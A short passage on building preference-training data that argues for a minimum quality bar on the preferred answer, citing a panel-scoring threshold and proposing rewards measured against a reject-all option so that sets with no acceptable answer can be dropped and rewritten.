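The preferred answer should also meet a minimum standard, since the best of 16 may still be bad. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025) has a panel of models answer each question and score one another's answers, and keeps a preferred answer only if it scores at least 0.85. A fixed cut-off doesn't work for scores from ordinary comparisons because they have no common zero point. Measuring rewards relative to a reject-all option provides one. The developer can then drop every set in which no answer scores above zero and ask a person or a stronger model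 to write a better answer.
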